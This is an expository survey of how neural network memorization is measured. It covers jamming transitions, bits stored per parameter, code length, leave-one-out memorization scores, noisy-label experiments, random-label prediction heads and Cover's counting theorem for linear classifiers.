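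Geiger and colleagues drew random inputs on a sphere, labelled each +1 or −1 at random, and trained fully connected ReLU networks with a single output. A point counted as fitted only if its output multiplied by its label was at least 0.5. They used a variant of hinge loss, which was zero for fitted points and half the square of the shortfall below 0.5 for the rest. Training could therefore finish with a loss of exactly zero, which is impossible with cross-entropy.

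One kind of experiment started with a network wide enough to fit all the points and narrowed it until training failed. The other kept the networks at about 8,000 parameters, with depths of 2, 3 and 5, and varied the number of points. These runs lasted up to ten million steps.

Training ended with every point fitted when there were fewer than 2.8 points per parameter. With more than 2.9, the number of unfitted points settled at about 0.75 per parameter. Between 2.8 and 2.9, the runs were still changing when they stopped. For a network of 8,000 parameters, the number of unfitted points jumps from zero to about 6,000 once the data set passes roughly 23,000 points.

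Very few of those 6,000 points were misclassified. Geiger and colleagues found that the number of misclassified points rose smoothly from zero, and very slowly at first. Most of the unfitted points had outputs with the right sign that fell short of 0.5. Requiring a minimum output therefore produces an abrupt limit, while an argmax count declines only gradually. A rule that accepts 99% correct labels would put the capacity a little higher.

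The jump occurs because training can get stuck only where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Each unfitted point makes the loss curve upwards along one direction in weight space. The other part of the curvature is downward along about half of the directions, but kinks in the ReLU function block the descent along some of them (between 21% and 25% of all directions in the experiments). Blocking the others takes at least one unfitted point for every four parameters, so the number of unfitted points has to fall all at once when the loss reaches zero.

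This argument also implies that a ReLU network with more than four parameters per point cannot get stuck. It is not a proof, because it relies partly on measured shares of directions. The threshold is also much higher than the roughly 0.35 parameters per point that networks needed in the experiments.

In a follow-up, *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) raised the required output to 1 and found a similar jump with random data. On MNIST digits labelled as odd or even, networks needed far fewer parameters than on random data, and the number needed grew more slowly as points were added.

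Whether the required output is 0.5 or 1 makes no difference to what a network can fit. Unlike Gardner's margin, the requirement does not account for the size of the weights, so any network that gives every output the right sign can meet it by scaling up its final layer. The measured limit of 2.8 to 2.9 points per parameter is therefore a capacity for correct predictions under a particular training procedure. The requirement only defines when training is complete.

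Geiger and colleagues repeated the narrowing experiment with cross-entropy and got similar results after a million steps. But in shorter runs, the networks did not fit the larger data sets at any width, so the limit depended on when training stopped. Spigler and colleagues note that limiting the training time blurs the transition for this reason. The exact position of the transition also depended mildly on the optimizer, batch size and learning rate.

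The margin matters again in later theory. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (2024) finds that networks whose hidden units each receive a separate part of the input have a sharp limit on the number of random labels they can fit. This limit depends on the required margin, and the paper identifies it with jamming. For a network of the same type with four ReLU units and no required margin, *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024) proves that fitting must fail above 3.11 points per input dimension. The network has one input weight per dimension, so this is also a limit per input weight. It is close to the 2.8 to 2.9 points per parameter that Geiger and colleagues measured, but their networks were fully connected, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

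In 2026, Liu found signs of jamming in a much simpler setting, a linear layer trained with cross-entropy and no minimum confidence or margin. Near the layer's capacity, the maximum curvature of the loss rose abruptly, and training needed smaller steps to stay stable. With 40 input dimensions, the layer got fewer labels right beyond its capacity than at its best point below it. Crowding can therefore also lower the number of labels that are correct by argmax, because it can make the learning rate too large for stable training.

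### How rarely experiments vary the threshold

No well-known random-label experiment seems to compare capacities at confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Researchers mostly either count correct predictions or, like Song and Ye, add up the stored bits over all the points without deciding whether each one is memorized.

Baygorrea and Gomes are typical in counting a noisy label as memorized when it has the highest predicted probability, and a data set as fitted when accuracy reaches 99.9%. They also track the average of each point's highest probability, but they don't require a minimum for individual points. One of their two information measures uses only the predicted labels, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. They treat this measure as the more conservative guide to when memorization happens.

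*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* trains 50 networks from different starting weights and records how often they predict each point's random label. This frequency is a graded alternative to confidence that distinguishes points a network nearly always stores from points it stores only occasionally. Rescaling the weights does not change it, but measuring it requires 50 training runs.

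The clearest sweep of a probability threshold uses language models and real text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each book and measures the share of the text that a model has memorized. Raising the threshold 100,000-fold lowered that share from 68.5% to 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, from 53.3% to 46.4% for *The Hunger Games*, and from 31.3% to 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The increase therefore removed between 9% and 19% of the text previously counted as memorized. This is weak evidence about random labels in small networks, where many points can sit close to the threshold.

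Some of the passages that still counted as memorized had probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶ or less, far too small for anyone to see the model produce them. They counted because the threshold for a long passage is even lower. A 3% confidence in one of 40 labels is much higher, but it is only 1.2 times the 2.5% that guessing would give.

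## Measuring memorization in bits

If a network assigns 90% probability to an example's training label, out of 40 possible labels, that is 36 times the probability a uniform guess would give. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio, about 5.2 bits, measures how much the network has stored about the label, without a cut-off for what counts as memorized. Adding these values over the training set gives the total number of bits stored.

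### From confidence to bits

Suppose someone wants to write down the label of one training point in as few binary digits as possible. Without any information about the label, this takes log₂V bits, or 5.32 when V = 40. With a network that gives the correct label probability p, the cost is −log₂p bits. A label with probability one costs nothing, and a label with probability one half costs one bit. The network therefore saves

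log₂V + log₂p

bits on that point. The memorized bits of a training set are the sum of these savings over all N points.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so no point can contribute more than log₂V. The total is therefore at most N·log₂V, the number of bits needed to specify all the labels, and it reaches that limit only if every confidence is one. The total is zero if the network guesses uniformly.

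This sum is the cross-entropy loss in different units. If L is the average loss in nats, the memorized bits are N·(log₂V − L/ln 2). With 40 possible labels, an average loss of 0.01 gives 5.31 of the maximum 5.32 bits per label, or 99.7%.

### Why the sum is a real code length

A label to which the network assigns a confidence of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits to encode, but a separate code for each label must use a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding avoids this limit by encoding all the labels as one number. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs and the trained network, but only the sender has the labels.

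1. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, runs the network on the first input and divides the interval into V parts, whose lengths are the network's probabilities.
2. The sender keeps the part that belongs to the correct label, divides it in the same way for the second input, and continues through the whole set.
3. The length of the final interval is the product of all the confidences. The sender transmits a binary fraction that lies inside it.
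4. The receiver runs the network on the same inputs and makes the same divisions. At each step, the part that contains the fraction gives the label.

An interval of length w contains a suitable fraction with fewer than −log₂w + 2 binary digits. Since w is the product of the confidences, −log₂w is the sum of −log₂ of each label's confidence. Rounding therefore adds at most two digits to the whole message, however many labels it contains.

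The code length leaves out the network itself, because the receiver already has it. Any information about random labels that is missing from the message must therefore be in the weights, apart from small savings due to chance. If a network that has had no contact with the labels assigns probability p to the correct label, that is V·p times the probability under a uniform guess. This factor averages exactly 1 over the V equally likely labels, and its product over all the points also averages 1. The chance that such a network saves k bits or more is therefore at most 1 in 2ᵏ, which is less than one in a thousand for 10 bits.

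### Four points worked out

The table shows four training points from a network with 40 possible labels. For the first three points, the network spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other labels. For the fourth, it puts almost all of it on one wrong label.

| Confidence in the correct label | Bits saved | Correct by argmax | Confidence of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.17 | yes | yes |
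| 0.5 | 4.32 | yes | no |
| 0.03 | 0.26 | yes | no |
| 0.001 | −4.64 | no | no |
| Total | 5.11 | 3 | 1 |

The network predicts three of the four labels correctly, but its total memorization is 5.11 bits, slightly less than for one fully stored label. With arithmetic coding, the four labels take at most 18 binary digits, compared with 22 without the network.

The total is so low because the confident error on the fourth point cancels most of what the network stored about the first. Together, those two points contribute only 0.53 bits. An error that gave the correct label a probability of 1 in 1,600 would cancel a perfectly stored label. Song and Ye point out that there is no limit to how many bits a single error can subtract. A probability of one in a million subtracts 14.6 bits, nearly as much as three perfectly stored labels add.

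A network also saves bits when it partly learns a label. Halving the probability it gives the correct label always reduces the saving by exactly one bit, so the second point still saves 81% as many bits as a fully memorized label. A network that correctly rules out 20 of the 40 possible labels for each of 1,000 points, and treats the other 20 as equally likely, saves 1,000 bits. That is as many as it would save by memorizing 188 labels completely, although it would guess only about 50 of the 1,000 labels correctly.

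The total doesn't show which points the network stored. If the network gave each of the four correct labels a confidence of 6.06%, it would also save 5.11 bits. All four predictions could then be correct without any of them having a confidence near 90%.

#### Setting losses to zero

Counting any point with a negative saving as zero stops errors from cancelling stored labels. The four points then total 9.75 bits, but this is no longer a code length, because the receiver would have to know which labels the sender had encoded without the network. A one-bit flag on each label would provide that information but reduce the saving to 5.75 bits. The flag matters little for long sequences. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applies the rule to sequences that carry 704 bits each, so a flag would add only about 0.14% to each sequence.

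The rule has a different drawback in their experiments, which start from models already trained on ordinary text. These models give random sequences very low probabilities. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, needs 1,068 bits on average to encode a sequence that a uniform guess encodes in 704. Training has to remove this 364-bit excess from a sequence before the measure rises above zero. With 3,200 sequences, an add-on to this model stored 54% of the bits. With 6,400, every sequence still needed more than 704 bits, so measured memorization was zero, although training had presumably changed many of the probabilities.

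### Recurrent networks and the share of correct labels

Researchers had measured random-label storage in bits before. A linear classifier's limit of two random points per input dimension equals 2 bits per weight, since each binary label carries one bit. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) investigated whether recurrent networks have a similar capacity. A recurrent network processes its input in steps and carries an internal state from one step to the next.

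They gave each network a fixed set of random binary inputs with random binary labels and read out its answer a few steps after the input. Training used cross-entropy, but the capacity measure used only a, the share of labels that the network predicted correctly:

bits = N·[1 + a·log₂a + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)].

This equals N when every label is correct and zero when half the labels are correct. It is N times the earlier formula for the bits per label when some labels may be wrong, with V = 2 and ε = 1 − a.

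The formula ignores confidence, so it can differ from the code length in either direction. Suppose a network gets 90% of its labels right and always gives its chosen label a probability of 99.9%. The formula gives 0.53 bits per label, but the saving in code length is only 0.002, because the confident errors add almost as many bits as the correct labels save. Suppose instead that a network has stored half of the labels with certainty and gives the rest a probability of 50%. It saves 0.5 bits per label, but it gets about 75% of them right, so the formula gives only 0.19.

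These differences probably had little effect on the capacities that Collins and colleagues reported. An automatic tuner chose the number of points and the training settings to maximize the number of stored bits. The best number of points was very close to the number of bits stored, which means the networks got nearly every label right.

The tuning took more than a thousand training runs for each network size. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters over several orders of magnitude, for six network designs and for depths of 1, 2 and 4 layers. The networks stored 3 to 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5. Designs with more gates, which control how much of the internal state changes at each step, stored slightly less. Networks that used ReLU stored only about 3.5 bits per parameter. Adding a few steps between the input and the answer increased storage.

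### Random text and language models

Morris and colleagues applied the code length to language models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Each token therefore acts as a label, and the memorized bits of a sequence are the savings summed over its tokens. The researchers drew every token uniformly at random from a fixed vocabulary. As with random labels, a model can beat a uniform guess only by storing its training sequences.

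They trained GPT-style transformers on increasingly large sets of these sequences. A model stores almost all of a small set, so the total stored at first grows in proportion to the set's size. Beyond a certain size, the total stops growing, and they took this maximum as the model's capacity. Capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of different widths and depths. At that rate, a model with a million parameters stores 3.6 million bits, or 450 kilobytes. Because gradient descent may not find the best weights, the measured capacity is a lower bound on what the architecture could store.

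The precision of the weights had little effect on how much data the models stored. Models with 16-bit weights stored 3.51 bits per parameter, and models with 32-bit weights stored 3.83, only 9% more. The stored data took up 22% of the memory in the 16-bit weights and 12% in the 32-bit weights.

#### Separating memorization from generalization

A uniform guess is the wrong baseline for real text, because a model can encode a sentence in fewer bits by learning grammar and common phrases. Morris and colleagues divide the information a model stores into generalization, which is about the process that produced the data, such as the English language, and unintended memorization, which is about the particular data set. When the data are random tokens, generalization is zero.

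To estimate the second part on real text, they replaced the uniform guess with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If a sentence takes 200 bits to encode under the reference model and 150 under the trained model, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. The result depends on the reference model. A better one that encoded the sentence in 160 bits would reduce the memorized amount to 10 bits, with no change to the trained model.

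As the text data sets grew, the models memorized until their capacity was full. Beyond that point, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize. This fits the idea that a model has to use patterns shared by many sentences once it can no longer store each sentence separately. The version published at the ICML conference in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of 3.6 bits and includes experiments on hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It also relates capacity and data set size to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data.

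Tan and colleagues avoid choosing a reference model of this kind by comparing training examples with unseen examples of the same task. They fine-tuned a model on 2,000 three-digit additions and measured how many bits it saved on those answers relative to the model before fine-tuning. They then subtracted the saving on 2,000 unseen additions, which can only come from getting better at addition. The difference was 215 bits. For control models trained on other additions it was 22 bits, so the model had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, or roughly a tenth of a bit per example.

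### Later measurements and criticism

Later researchers have found figures both close to 3.6 and well below it.

| Source | Network and data | How the bits are counted | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Recurrent networks, random binary labels | Share of correct labels | 3 to 6 |
| Morris and colleagues | Transformers, random token sequences | Code length | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
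| Tan and colleagues | Pretrained transformer with 2.2 million parameters, random token sequences | Code length, losses set to zero | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | One-layer transformers, at least 1,560 random facts | All labels correct by argmax | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *Local Redundancy* | Time-series model and vision model, synthetic data | Cross-entropy | 1.7 and 1.0 |
| Song and Ye | Two-layer transformers, random labels | Code length | 0.785 |

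Tan and colleagues come closest to repeating the original experiment. They retrained all the weights of a small language model on random sequences and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. Memorization that has stopped increasing with data set size can therefore still increase with longer training, although by the end doubling the training time added only 2–4%.

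Basareh and colleagues argue that Morris and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size in their earlier capacity measurements. With a fixed batch size and a fixed number of steps, a model sees each sequence fewer times as the data set grows, which could make measured memorization plateau before the model reaches its capacity. As evidence that repetition matters, they cite Allen-Zhu and Li's study of synthetic biographies, in which transformers stored 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit per parameter when they saw it 100 times.

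The criticism accurately describes the method, but it has not led to a higher figure. With up to 40,000 passes over the data and a much wider search for good settings, Basareh and colleagues measured at most about 2.2 bits per parameter. One likely reason is that they counted only data sets in which the model predicted every fact correctly, whereas the code length also includes partial knowledge of data sets too large for the model to fit.

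Unlike the code length, their count also does not depend on the network's confidence. The hand-written network from the 2026 challenge makes the same predictions whether its output weights are −2 or −0.002, but with weights of −0.002 its memorized bits, measured by code length, would be close to zero. Tan and colleagues found a similar effect in training. They froze a randomly initialized transformer and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, on top of it. The frozen output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%, and the adapter stored 0.71 bits per added weight. When they also trained a single number that multiplied all the logits, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per added weight.

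Regularization may explain part of Song and Ye's low figure, which they use to calculate their capacity fraction. They trained with strong weight decay, which keeps the logits small, and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They also counted negative savings against the total. The type of network matters too. In *Local Redundancy* (2026), a time-series model levelled off at 1.7 bits per parameter and a vision model at 1.0, while Liu's small MLPs stored about 2.4.

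The number of bits stored per weight also depends on where the weights are placed. Tan and colleagues trained adapters of about 37,000 weights on the same frozen model. An adapter on the model's perceptron layers stored 3.06 bits per weight, compared with 2.03 for one on its attention layers.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of undisclosed language models from the facts they can recall. It cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter as a theoretical link between recalled facts and model size. For a given number of bits stored, the estimated number of parameters can vary by a factor of two from that range alone. Including the small networks in the table would widen this to a factor of about five, even without the recurrent ones.

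## Comparing with a network that never saw the point

When a network correctly labels a training photograph of a cat, it may have stored the label, or it may have learned from other photographs what cats look like. A direct way to test this is to train the network again without that photograph. If the retrained network still answers "cat", the answer did not depend on having seen the photograph. Counting correct predictions cannot separate the two cases, and code length can do so only with a good reference model.

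Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, turned this test into a definition in 2019. The leave-one-out score of a training point i is

score(i) = Pr[correct on i | trained with i] − Pr[correct on i | trained without i].

The probabilities account for the randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the points. If 99% of networks trained with a point predict its label, and 96% of networks trained without it do, the point's score is 0.03. A cat labelled "airplane" scores 1 if every network trained with it predicts "airplane" and no network trained without it does. The score describes a training procedure on a particular data set, so it cannot be computed from a single trained network.

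### Estimating the score from random subsets

Measuring the score directly is expensive. An error of about 0.1 requires roughly 100 networks trained without the point, which comes to five million training runs for 50,000 points. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by leaving out many points at once:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this thousands of times. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (50,000 training photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet.
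3. For each point, find the share of networks that predict its label among those that trained on it. Subtract the same share among those that did not.

Every network contributes to the score of every point. With 4,000 runs, about 2,800 networks train on a given photograph and 1,200 do not, so the standard error of its score is at most 0.017.

The estimate differs slightly from the definition because each network trains on only 70% of the data. Suppose a training set contains two nearly identical photographs that resemble nothing else in it. Each scores 0 under the definition, because a network trained without one can still learn its label from the other. In the estimate, 30% of the networks that did not train on one photograph did not train on the other either, so the score is near 0.3.

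Feldman and Zhang treated a score of 0.25 or more as significant memorization, and considered the exact cut-off unimportant. When they trained a 50-layer network with more than 20 million parameters on CIFAR-100, 18,099 photographs, or 36% of the training set, reached that score. Many of these were unusual photographs with correct labels. The researchers identified 964 memorized photographs that each made a particular test image much easier to classify. Removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, about as much as removing 11,000 photographs at random.

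They also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer from scratch on the subsets. This time just 38 photographs scored above 0.25. The earlier layers had already been trained on every photograph, and had learned to represent the memorized ones much like others of the same class. A valid comparison therefore requires retraining the whole network.

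### Random labels give the same answer as counting

When all the labels are random, the second probability can be calculated without an experiment. A network that has not trained on a point predicts its label correctly with probability 1/V on average, where V is the number of possible labels. A fitted point therefore has an average score of 1 − 1/V, which is 0.975 for 40 possible labels, 0.9 for 10 and 0.5 for 2.

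The scores of all N points add up to the number of correct predictions minus N/V. Dividing this sum by 1 − 1/V gives the argmax definition's count of stored labels, which is corrected for lucky guesses. For a network that predicts 900 of 1,000 binary labels correctly, the scores add up to 400, and 400/0.5 gives 800 stored labels, as before.

The agreement holds for totals but not for each point. Suppose there are two possible labels and the network fits every point. If networks trained without a point always make the same prediction for it, half the points score 1 and the other half 0. If they predict each label half the time, every point scores 0.5. A cut-off of 0.25 would count half the points as memorized in the first case and all of them in the second. With 40 labels the two counts nearly match, because at least 97.5% of the points pass the cut-off either way.

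Giving every label the same number of points helps with the argmax count but can make this comparison misleading. Suppose there are 500 points with each of two labels, and a network always outputs the more common label. When it is trained on all 1,000 points, the labels are tied and it gets half of the points right. When one point is left out, that point's label is in the minority by 499 to 500, so the network always gets it wrong. Every point therefore scores 0.5, the same average as for a network that has stored every label. Training on random 70% subsets almost removes this effect, because the label counts in the subsets vary by much more than one, and the score falls to about 0.03.

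### Where the definitions diverge

The definitions give different results once some labels follow a rule. The numbers in the table are invented and assume ten classes and a network that fits all its training points.

| Training point | Correct when trained with it | Correct when trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat, labelled "cat" | 100% | 97% | 0.03 |
| Unusual cat, labelled "cat" | 100% | 20% | 0.80 |
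| Typical cat, labelled "truck" | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Noise image with a random label | 100% | 10% on average | 0.90 on average |

The network has memorized all four points by the argmax definition, but it has hardly memorized the typical cat by the leave-one-out score. The mislabelled cat scores higher than the noise image because networks trained without it have learned to classify it as "cat", so they predict "truck" less often than chance.

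The two views also differ on larger networks. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (2023), Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues estimated the scores from 400 subsets for networks of 8 to 110 layers. On CIFAR-100 the average score rose up to a depth of 20 layers and then fell slightly. Up to that depth, accuracy rose faster on training points than on unseen points. In deeper networks, accuracy on training points was already about 100%, while accuracy on unseen points kept improving. With random labels the average could not fall for this reason, because accuracy on unseen points stays at 1/V whatever the network's size.

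### Accuracy on corrupted points

Measuring memorization takes less computation with noisy labels. An experimenter who changes some labels on purpose knows which points are corrupted and what their true labels were. A network that has learned the rule but never seen a particular corrupted point will almost never predict that point's wrong label, so the second term of the leave-one-out score is close to zero. The average score of the corrupted points is then close to the share of them that a network trained on them predicts with their wrong labels, so training one network is enough to estimate it.

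The experimenter has to exclude random labels that happen to be correct. If the random labels are uniform over ten classes, a network that has learned the rule perfectly and memorized nothing still matches about 10% of them, which could be mistaken for 10% memorization. With two classes, the figure would be about 50%.

A network's mistakes can also match the noisy label by chance, especially early in training. Baygorrea and Gomes found that after one epoch the share of corrupted points predicted with their noisy label was already at or slightly above chance, while the information measure they used was near zero. In some conditions the share therefore passed their preset threshold for the start of memorization within a few epochs, before any memorization had happened. The problem was worst with pair-flip noise, which changes labels from one class to one fixed other class. As the flip rate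 rises, the wrong labels themselves increasingly form a rule.

For uniform noise at rates up to 80%, the share and the information measure gave starting points for memorization within about five epochs of each other. Even in these cases, a network predicts other labels for some corrupted points before it learns the noisy ones. At the 80% rate, around epoch 16, the network gave 36% of the corrupted points a label that was neither the true one nor the noisy one, and this fell to 3% by epoch 200.

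### Learning the rule before the noise

Arpit and colleagues helped establish the usual account of noisy labels, that networks learn the rule first and the exceptions later. They replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained small MLPs and convolutional networks. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the networks fitted the training set, then declined as they fitted the noise. This evidence was indirect because they measured training accuracy on the whole set, not on the corrupted points alone.

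They also found that dropout could limit how well a network fitted random labels without lowering its accuracy on real images, and took this as a sign that networks do not rely on memorization to learn. Feldman and Zhang object that the regularized networks still memorized a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on 40,000 four-digit additions, of which 2%, 5% or 10% had a false answer. Every digit of a false answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true sum. The researchers scored the first digit the models predicted for each corrupted addition against both the false label and the true one.

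By step 4,000 the network gave the true first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had seen only false answers to them. After step 5,000 it shifted to the false answers. When training ended at step 12,000, it was nearly perfect on the clean training sums and on unseen sums, and it reproduced nearly all the false labels. In a second task, with questions such as who is the crush of Adam's mentor, the network also gave the true answers first and the false ones later.

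The network still computed the true answer after it had stored the false one. Du and colleagues applied its output layer to its intermediate states. After the third of four layers, this gave the true digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the false digit for about 10%. After the fourth, it gave the true digit for about 0% and the false digit for about 100%. The network seemed to store the false answers through small shifts in neurons it already used for addition. When the researchers restored those neurons' activity from an earlier point in training, the false answers largely disappeared and unseen sums were unaffected.

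These networks had far more capacity than they needed to store the false answers. A false answer with four wrong digits takes about 12.3 bits to specify, so 2,000 of them take about 25,000 bits. The main network had roughly three million parameters, so this is less than 0.01 bits per parameter, compared with the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured on random text. Yet a deeper and narrower network, with about half as many parameters, failed to store all the false answers. It was probably limited by its training rather than its capacity.

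Networks can also fit noisy labels faster than clean ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this in arithmetic experiments, where the gap was larger when there was less noise. Accuracy on unseen problems improved much later, which is a case of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training set long before it learns the rule. The pattern held for three optimizers. Networks seem to learn the rule first only when finding it is easier than storing the individual answers.

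### Storing facts and learning a rule together

The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues is simple enough to calculate when one network can both learn a rule and memorize random labels. Each input is a list of D Gaussian random numbers, and each label is +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows the rule and is set by which side of a hidden plane the input is on. With probability ε, the label is set by a coin flip, and the paper calls it a fact. The training data do not mark which labels are facts.

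The evaluator can, and measures two errors. The generalization error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the rule. The memorization error is the share of facts that it gets wrong. It is measured over all facts, including the roughly half that agree with the rule by chance. A learner that knows the rule but has stored no facts therefore has a memorization error of 50%, and an error of 10% means that it has stored 80% of the facts.

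A linear classifier does badly at the combined task. Its weights can point along the hidden direction to capture the rule, or turn away from it to fit the facts. Farné and colleagues found no penalty strength at which both errors were reasonably low.

Nonlinear models can separate the two jobs. The paper analyses kernel models, which behave like an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer whose input weights stay random while only the output weights train. Let K(ρ) be the similarity of the hidden layer's responses to two inputs, where ρ is 0 for unrelated inputs and 1 for identical ones. Two quantities matter:

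- a = K′(0), the linear part, which carries what the model learns at one point over to other points;
- b = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0), the nonlinear part, which is an extra response that a point shares only with itself. The model can use it to change one label without disturbing the rest.

With squared error, the penalty that gives the lowest generalization error is

λ = a·(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b,

or zero if this is negative. With almost no penalty, any model with b above zero recalls every fact. The model therefore recalls all the facts at its best setting for the rule if b/a is at least π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1. At exactly that ratio it also learns the rule as well as any model of this kind. Above it, the model still stores the facts but learns the rule less well.

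The required ratio is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts, 1.45 for 20% and 5.28 for 50%. Common activation functions have lower ratios, such as 0.36 for ReLU and 0.09 for the smooth, S-shaped erf function, so both need a penalty that leaves some facts unlearned to learn the rule as well as possible. Farné and colleagues found that ReLU could still fit nearly all the facts while learning the rule only slightly less well.

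These models are slow to learn the rule, whether or not they store the facts. With squared error and a large data set, 100 times more data reduces the generalization error about tenfold, while an ideal learner would reduce it 100-fold. It is an open question whether a network that trains its hidden layer can match the ideal learner's rate and still recall the facts.

The researchers also tested trained networks on photographs. Cats had the label +1 and dogs −1, and 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were cars with random labels. They trained each network, froze all but its output layer, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With a four-layer convolutional network, the output layer that was best at telling cats from dogs still gave every car its random label. With a two-layer network it got some of the cars' labels wrong, and with random hidden weights it got many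 wrong. The test is probably easier than the theoretical model, because the randomly labeled images all belong to one recognizable category.

### An extra output that predicts random labels

Corrupting labels changes the task that a network learns. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), describes a way to study memorization without changing the task. Every training point keeps its true label and also receives a random one, fixed at the start. An extra output layer, the head, learns to predict the random label from the network's last internal representation. The random labels affect only the head's weights, and the rest of the network trains on the true labels as usual.

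The idea comes from Rademacher complexity, which some classical generalization bounds use. To measure it on N inputs, we give each input xᵢ a random label σᵢ, either +1 or −1, and find the function h in the family that maximizes the average of σᵢ·h(xᵢ). The complexity is the mean of this maximum over many random draws of the labels. If h outputs only +1 or −1, the average of σᵢ·h(xᵢ) equals twice the accuracy minus one, so chance accuracy gives 0 and a perfect fit gives 1.

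With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the family then satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + complexity + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

For N = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. If the best functions match 60% of random labels, the complexity is 0.2, and error on new data exceeds training error by at most about 0.22. Nobody can search a whole family of networks for the best function, so Becker and colleagues use the head's accuracy as a stand-in.

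The ImageNet experiment used a large vision transformer and 100,000 possible random labels. By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the labels. Given the first layer's output instead of the last layer's, it predicted almost none, and it also failed on an untrained network. So the head needs a representation shaped by training, even though the random labels were not used in that training.

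To check the method, the researchers trained whole networks on random labels alone. These were small convolutional networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 possible labels. Their results had a correlation of 0.93 with the head's accuracy on the same designs. This supports using the method to rank networks by capacity, but any two measures that rise with width would correlate strongly.

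The head's accuracy also depends on its size. With 1,024 possible labels, it predicted the random labels correctly only on small subsets of CIFAR-100, while a larger head could reach 100% on the full set. The main CIFAR-100 network has under three million parameters, and the standard head adds about 2.6 million weights. The 50,000 random labels take about 660,000 bits, or a quarter of a bit per weight in the head, and the head must hold all of this information because no other part of the network learns from the random labels. Its accuracy therefore measures how easily a simple layer can tell the training points apart using the network's representation, not how many bits the network itself has stored.

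The researchers also reversed the method, adding a penalty that trained the network to make the random labels hard to predict. On ImageNet with 10% noisy labels, this lowered accuracy on the noisy points while accuracy on the intact ones stayed high, so the head's accuracy and the noisy-label measure changed together. Without added noise, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 has too few examples per class for a network to do well without memorization.

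Across CIFAR-100 photographs, the share of 50 networks whose head predicted a photograph's random label had a correlation of only 0.08 with the photograph's leave-one-out score. Repeated measurements of the head's results correlated at about 0.9, so noise in them does not explain the low correlation. The leave-one-out score depends on whether a network can infer the true label from other photographs, but a random label cannot be inferred that way. A photograph with a near-duplicate can therefore be easy to memorize and still have a low leave-one-out score.

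## Number of samples and input dimension in a linear network

Counting a network's correct predictions is enough to show how many random labels it can store. For a linear layer with two possible labels, this number is known exactly.

### Cover's count for two labels

A linear layer with two labels divides a D-dimensional input space with a flat boundary through the origin, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Adding a constant term lets the boundary shift away from the origin, which has the same effect as one more input dimension. N points can be labelled in 2ᴺ ways, and *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) counts how many of these labellings a boundary through the origin can produce. The count assumes only that the points are in general position, meaning that no D of them are linearly dependent. Gaussian inputs meet this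 condition with probability one.

The proof adds points one at a time. Let S(N, D) be the number of labellings of N points that a boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the steps:

1. Take a labelling that some boundary separates, and add a new point. The boundary puts the point on one side, so the labelling extends in at least one way.
2. It extends in both ways only if a boundary that separates the old points can also pass through the new one. A tiny tilt then puts the new point on either side.
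3. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so S(N, D − 1) labellings extend in both ways.

This gives S(N + 1, D) = S(N, D) + S(N, D − 1). A single point can take either label, so S(1, D) = 2. Repeating the step from there gives twice the sum of C(N − 1, k) for k from 0 to D − 1, where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from N − 1. In two dimensions, a line through the origin can produce 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the probability that a boundary can fit random labels:

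P(N, D) = 2^(1−N) · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D−1)].

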